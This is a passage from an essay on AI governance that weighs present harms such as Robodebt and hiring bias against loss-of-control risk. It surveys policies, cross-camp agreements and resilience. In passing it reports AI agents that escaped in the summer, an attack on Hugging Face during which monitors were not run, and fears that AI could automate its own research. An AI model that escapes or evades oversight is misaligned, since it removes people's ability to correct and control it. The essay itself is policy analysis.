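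Loi and colleagues object to the larger estimates as well, because they come from asking experts for their opinions, whereas a coin's chance of landing heads comes from repeated tosses. Price thinks this is a difference of degree, since engineers had no large trials of the space shuttle either. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions, two of which killed the crew, so the engineers' rough judgement was far better than no estimate. Price acknowledges that the comparison with AI is imperfect.

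Loi and colleagues also suspect that people apply this reasoning selectively. Human rights violations, for example, could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They consider this route to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as misalignment, but it gets much less attention, perhaps because it is harder to model. This is a fair complaint about which risks people include. Anyone who accepts it would give some present harms more weight, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative account does, but would still be comparing expected losses.

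Their objection about rights is more fundamental, because it would hold even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Expected loss counts a person whom a government has wronged as one unit in a total, so large enough losses elsewhere can outweigh the harm to that person. Loi and colleagues prefer an approach in which benefits to other people cannot simply cancel out a violation of someone's basic rights. For example, the Australian government had to repay the victims of Robodebt and could not have kept their money by promising to spend it on preventing pandemics.

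This objection is convincing about what wrongdoers owe their victims, but less useful to a foundation that has wronged nobody and must choose between two grants. The people who would die in a catastrophe also have rights, and the objection includes no limit on how much risk a company may impose on them without their consent. Governments can respect both concerns by refusing to violate anyone's rights for a better overall outcome, then using expected losses to divide the money and time they are free to allocate.

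Fear can also lead to bad laws. An essay in New Humanist warns that frightened democracies resort to emergency powers and suspend freedoms. It argues that legislators should debate new laws in public, limit their scope and be able to reverse them. The European Union's AI Act meets most of these standards, but it has no expiry date that would force legislators to reconsider it.

Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, draws a very different lesson from the agents that escaped in the summer: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." The two positions can be combined, because a law that lapses after three years unless legislators renew it can still be as strict as Futrelle would like.

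### Sorting policies by what they do to both problems

Since nobody can settle the probability, legislators could start with policies that would be worth having whether the risk is high or low. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, in the Indian Express, is sceptical of researchers' estimates of extinction risk, but adds that "rejecting the prediction does not require rejecting the precaution". It suggests practical questions for regulators, such as whether a person can withdraw a system's access and actually stop it.

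| Policy | Effect on present harms | Effect on loss of control | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals that many people have suffered the same error | Warns other companies what agents have done | Companies may look less hard for incidents |
| Outside audits | Can find bias and dangerous advice | Can find dangerous abilities and weak monitoring | Auditors who depend on the companies may give false reassurance |
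| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff expose an unlawful scheme | Lets staff expose warnings that managers ignored | Staff may disclose dangerous technical details |
| Company liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Gives companies a reason to pay for safeguards | Companies may avoid putting warnings in writing |
| Licensing a few developers | Changes little about how customers use AI | Gives regulators fewer companies to watch | Licence holders gain money and power |
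| Restricting open models | Removes some tools for fraud, and also tools for studying bias | Makes it harder to strip out safeguards or run copies that nobody can recall | Everyone else depends on a few companies |
| Pausing development | Leaves existing systems in use | Gives safety researchers more time | Benefits arrive later, and rivals outside the pause may catch up |

The first four policies serve both purposes because they concern how companies and governments behave, and similar carelessness can lead to either kind of harm. If reporting had been mandatory, the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May might have reached someone who understood what it meant. An Australian official with strong legal protection might have made the 2014 advice on Robodebt public.

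These policies still need to cover both problems explicitly. An auditor who tests only whether a model can hack computers won't discover that it rejects qualified women for jobs. Liability is a good deterrent for a break-in at another company, but it becomes weaker as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

Licensing and restrictions on open models limit who has advanced AI. That could make loss of control easier to prevent, but it could also help a small group seize power. Sole access to the best systems was the most worrying danger that Davidson and his co-authors described. A pause that binds every developer avoids this problem, but governments would have to inspect computing centres in many countries to enforce it.

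In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor also object that policies that keep powerful AI in few hands are brittle, because they depend on a single barrier that fails if one capable model leaks. In their earlier essay for the institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble electricity or the internet, whose main drawbacks were problems such as inequality.

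The probability of catastrophe matters much more for these policies than for incident reports or audits. Someone who puts it at 10% might accept several years of concentrated power to reduce it, but someone who puts it at one in a million would be foolish to. Legislators can require companies to report incidents without deciding which estimate is right.

### Agreement without a shared theory

The two camps asked for some of the same things from the start. *Future Shock* recounts that the March 2023 letter calling for a pause also proposed audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify synthetic images and text. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues replied two days later that they agreed with some of its recommendations. They wanted companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and be accountable for what their products produce. But they thought the letter's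 talk of powerful digital minds had overshadowed its useful proposals.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) had already suggested that people could cooperate despite such differences through an "incompletely theorised agreement", a term from constitutional law for accepting the same practical rule for different reasons. Such agreements suit urgent decisions when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. For example, governments with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Similarly, one person might want limits on military AI systems because they kill civilians now, and another because they could one day escape control.

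Stix and Maas list three other areas where this could work: deciding what research is safe to publish, fighting AI-generated disinformation, and protecting people from systems that quietly shape their opinions. They also think experts lose influence when they are divided. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to influence policy. These are only a few chosen cases, and scientists may find it easier to unite behind policies that governments are already inclined to adopt.

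Supporters of agreements between people who dispute the risk admit that these can break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out their limits. The parties may also settle on something vague, such as a joint statement that developers should be responsible, which would change nothing and might end a useful argument too early. A certification scheme with named safety tests would change what companies do.

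A later, much more specific attempt came in November 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared views with three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, all of them wanted independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and prompt public information about safety incidents. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that today's AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

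They also agreed on some forecasts, including that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. AI systems have since solved famous problems in mathematics, so that forecast already looks poor. But the policies they agreed on are still just as sensible, which is what Stix and Maas would hope for from an agreement that does not rest on a theory.

The group remained divided over what to do about AI that can do virtually everything people can. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can manage AI with other controls alongside alignment. The forecasters expect those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, which would make solving alignment essential. Shared policies on audits and incidents do not settle this question, on which the most expensive decisions depend.

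### Who decides what counts as a risk

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggest that the dispute would be calmer if people used ordinary risk management. Companies commonly place each danger on a grid by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity causing it. A chemical company can prepare for a spill next week while planning for the day when its whole business becomes unsustainable. If one executive raised the first danger and another raised the second, nobody would accuse either of creating a distraction.

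The grid helps people see that taking a risk seriously doesn't always mean acting on it at once, but it is too coarse for this dispute. A 1% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance would both go in the low-likelihood box, although the first is 10 million times the second and they led to opposite rankings in the example above.

Sætra and Danaher also separate the size of a risk from the political effects of talking about it, but they doubt that every critic will accept the separation. Emily Bender, for example, has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Someone who thinks the other side is acting in bad faith has little reason to fill in a grid with them.

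Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, criticized the whole field of AI safety over the question of who decides. In a July 2023 article in *Science*, excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, they noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that they wanted researchers to study AI together with the people and institutions around it.

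The July attack on Hugging Face supports them, since OpenAI did not run its working monitors on the tests. Lazar also helped organise a November 2023 meeting that brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the meeting.

Others think a broad definition of safety helps nobody. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who calls it absurd to use one term both for preventing extinction and for making AI-generated pictures more diverse. He is right that these are different tasks, and a regulator with a single safety budget could easily neglect one of them. Separate budgets would prevent that without excluding either group from the discussion.

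### Resilience and irreversible loss

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that both sides give institutions too little attention. One side expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, so it concentrates on speeding up or slowing down its arrival. The other wants to protect existing professions and rules from change. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens.

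Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may discover drugs much faster, but patients will not benefit if clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe. An enthusiast may forget the trials, and a defender of the current system may mention them without asking how to speed them up.

Narayanan and Kapoor want a similar change in how people deal with danger. Alignment would be one defence among many, and resilience, which they call the most neglected, would become central. A resilient society can absorb damage and recover from it. For example, a hospital with offline records can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, whether a criminal or an escaped AI agent caused it, so this defence is worth having under almost any estimate of the risk. They think governments have neglected resilience partly because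 it depends on competent everyday policymaking, and because rules for AI companies are easier to justify than demands on society at large.

Resilience could also make loss of control less likely, since AI agents would find it harder to break into well-defended computers. But recovery requires people who can still act, and backups and emergency plans would be of little use against a system that could anticipate them and stop people from carrying them out. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* reports that he fears AI could soon automate AI research and set off a rapid rise in its abilities.

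The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, makes the same reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects self-improving AI to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. If it is right, people would have to prevent the loss of control in the first place, and money for resilience would mainly help with lesser disasters.

Kapoor and colleagues take AI self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. They think the gap is growing between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, such as deciding what to research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, the case for relying mainly on resilience will weaken.
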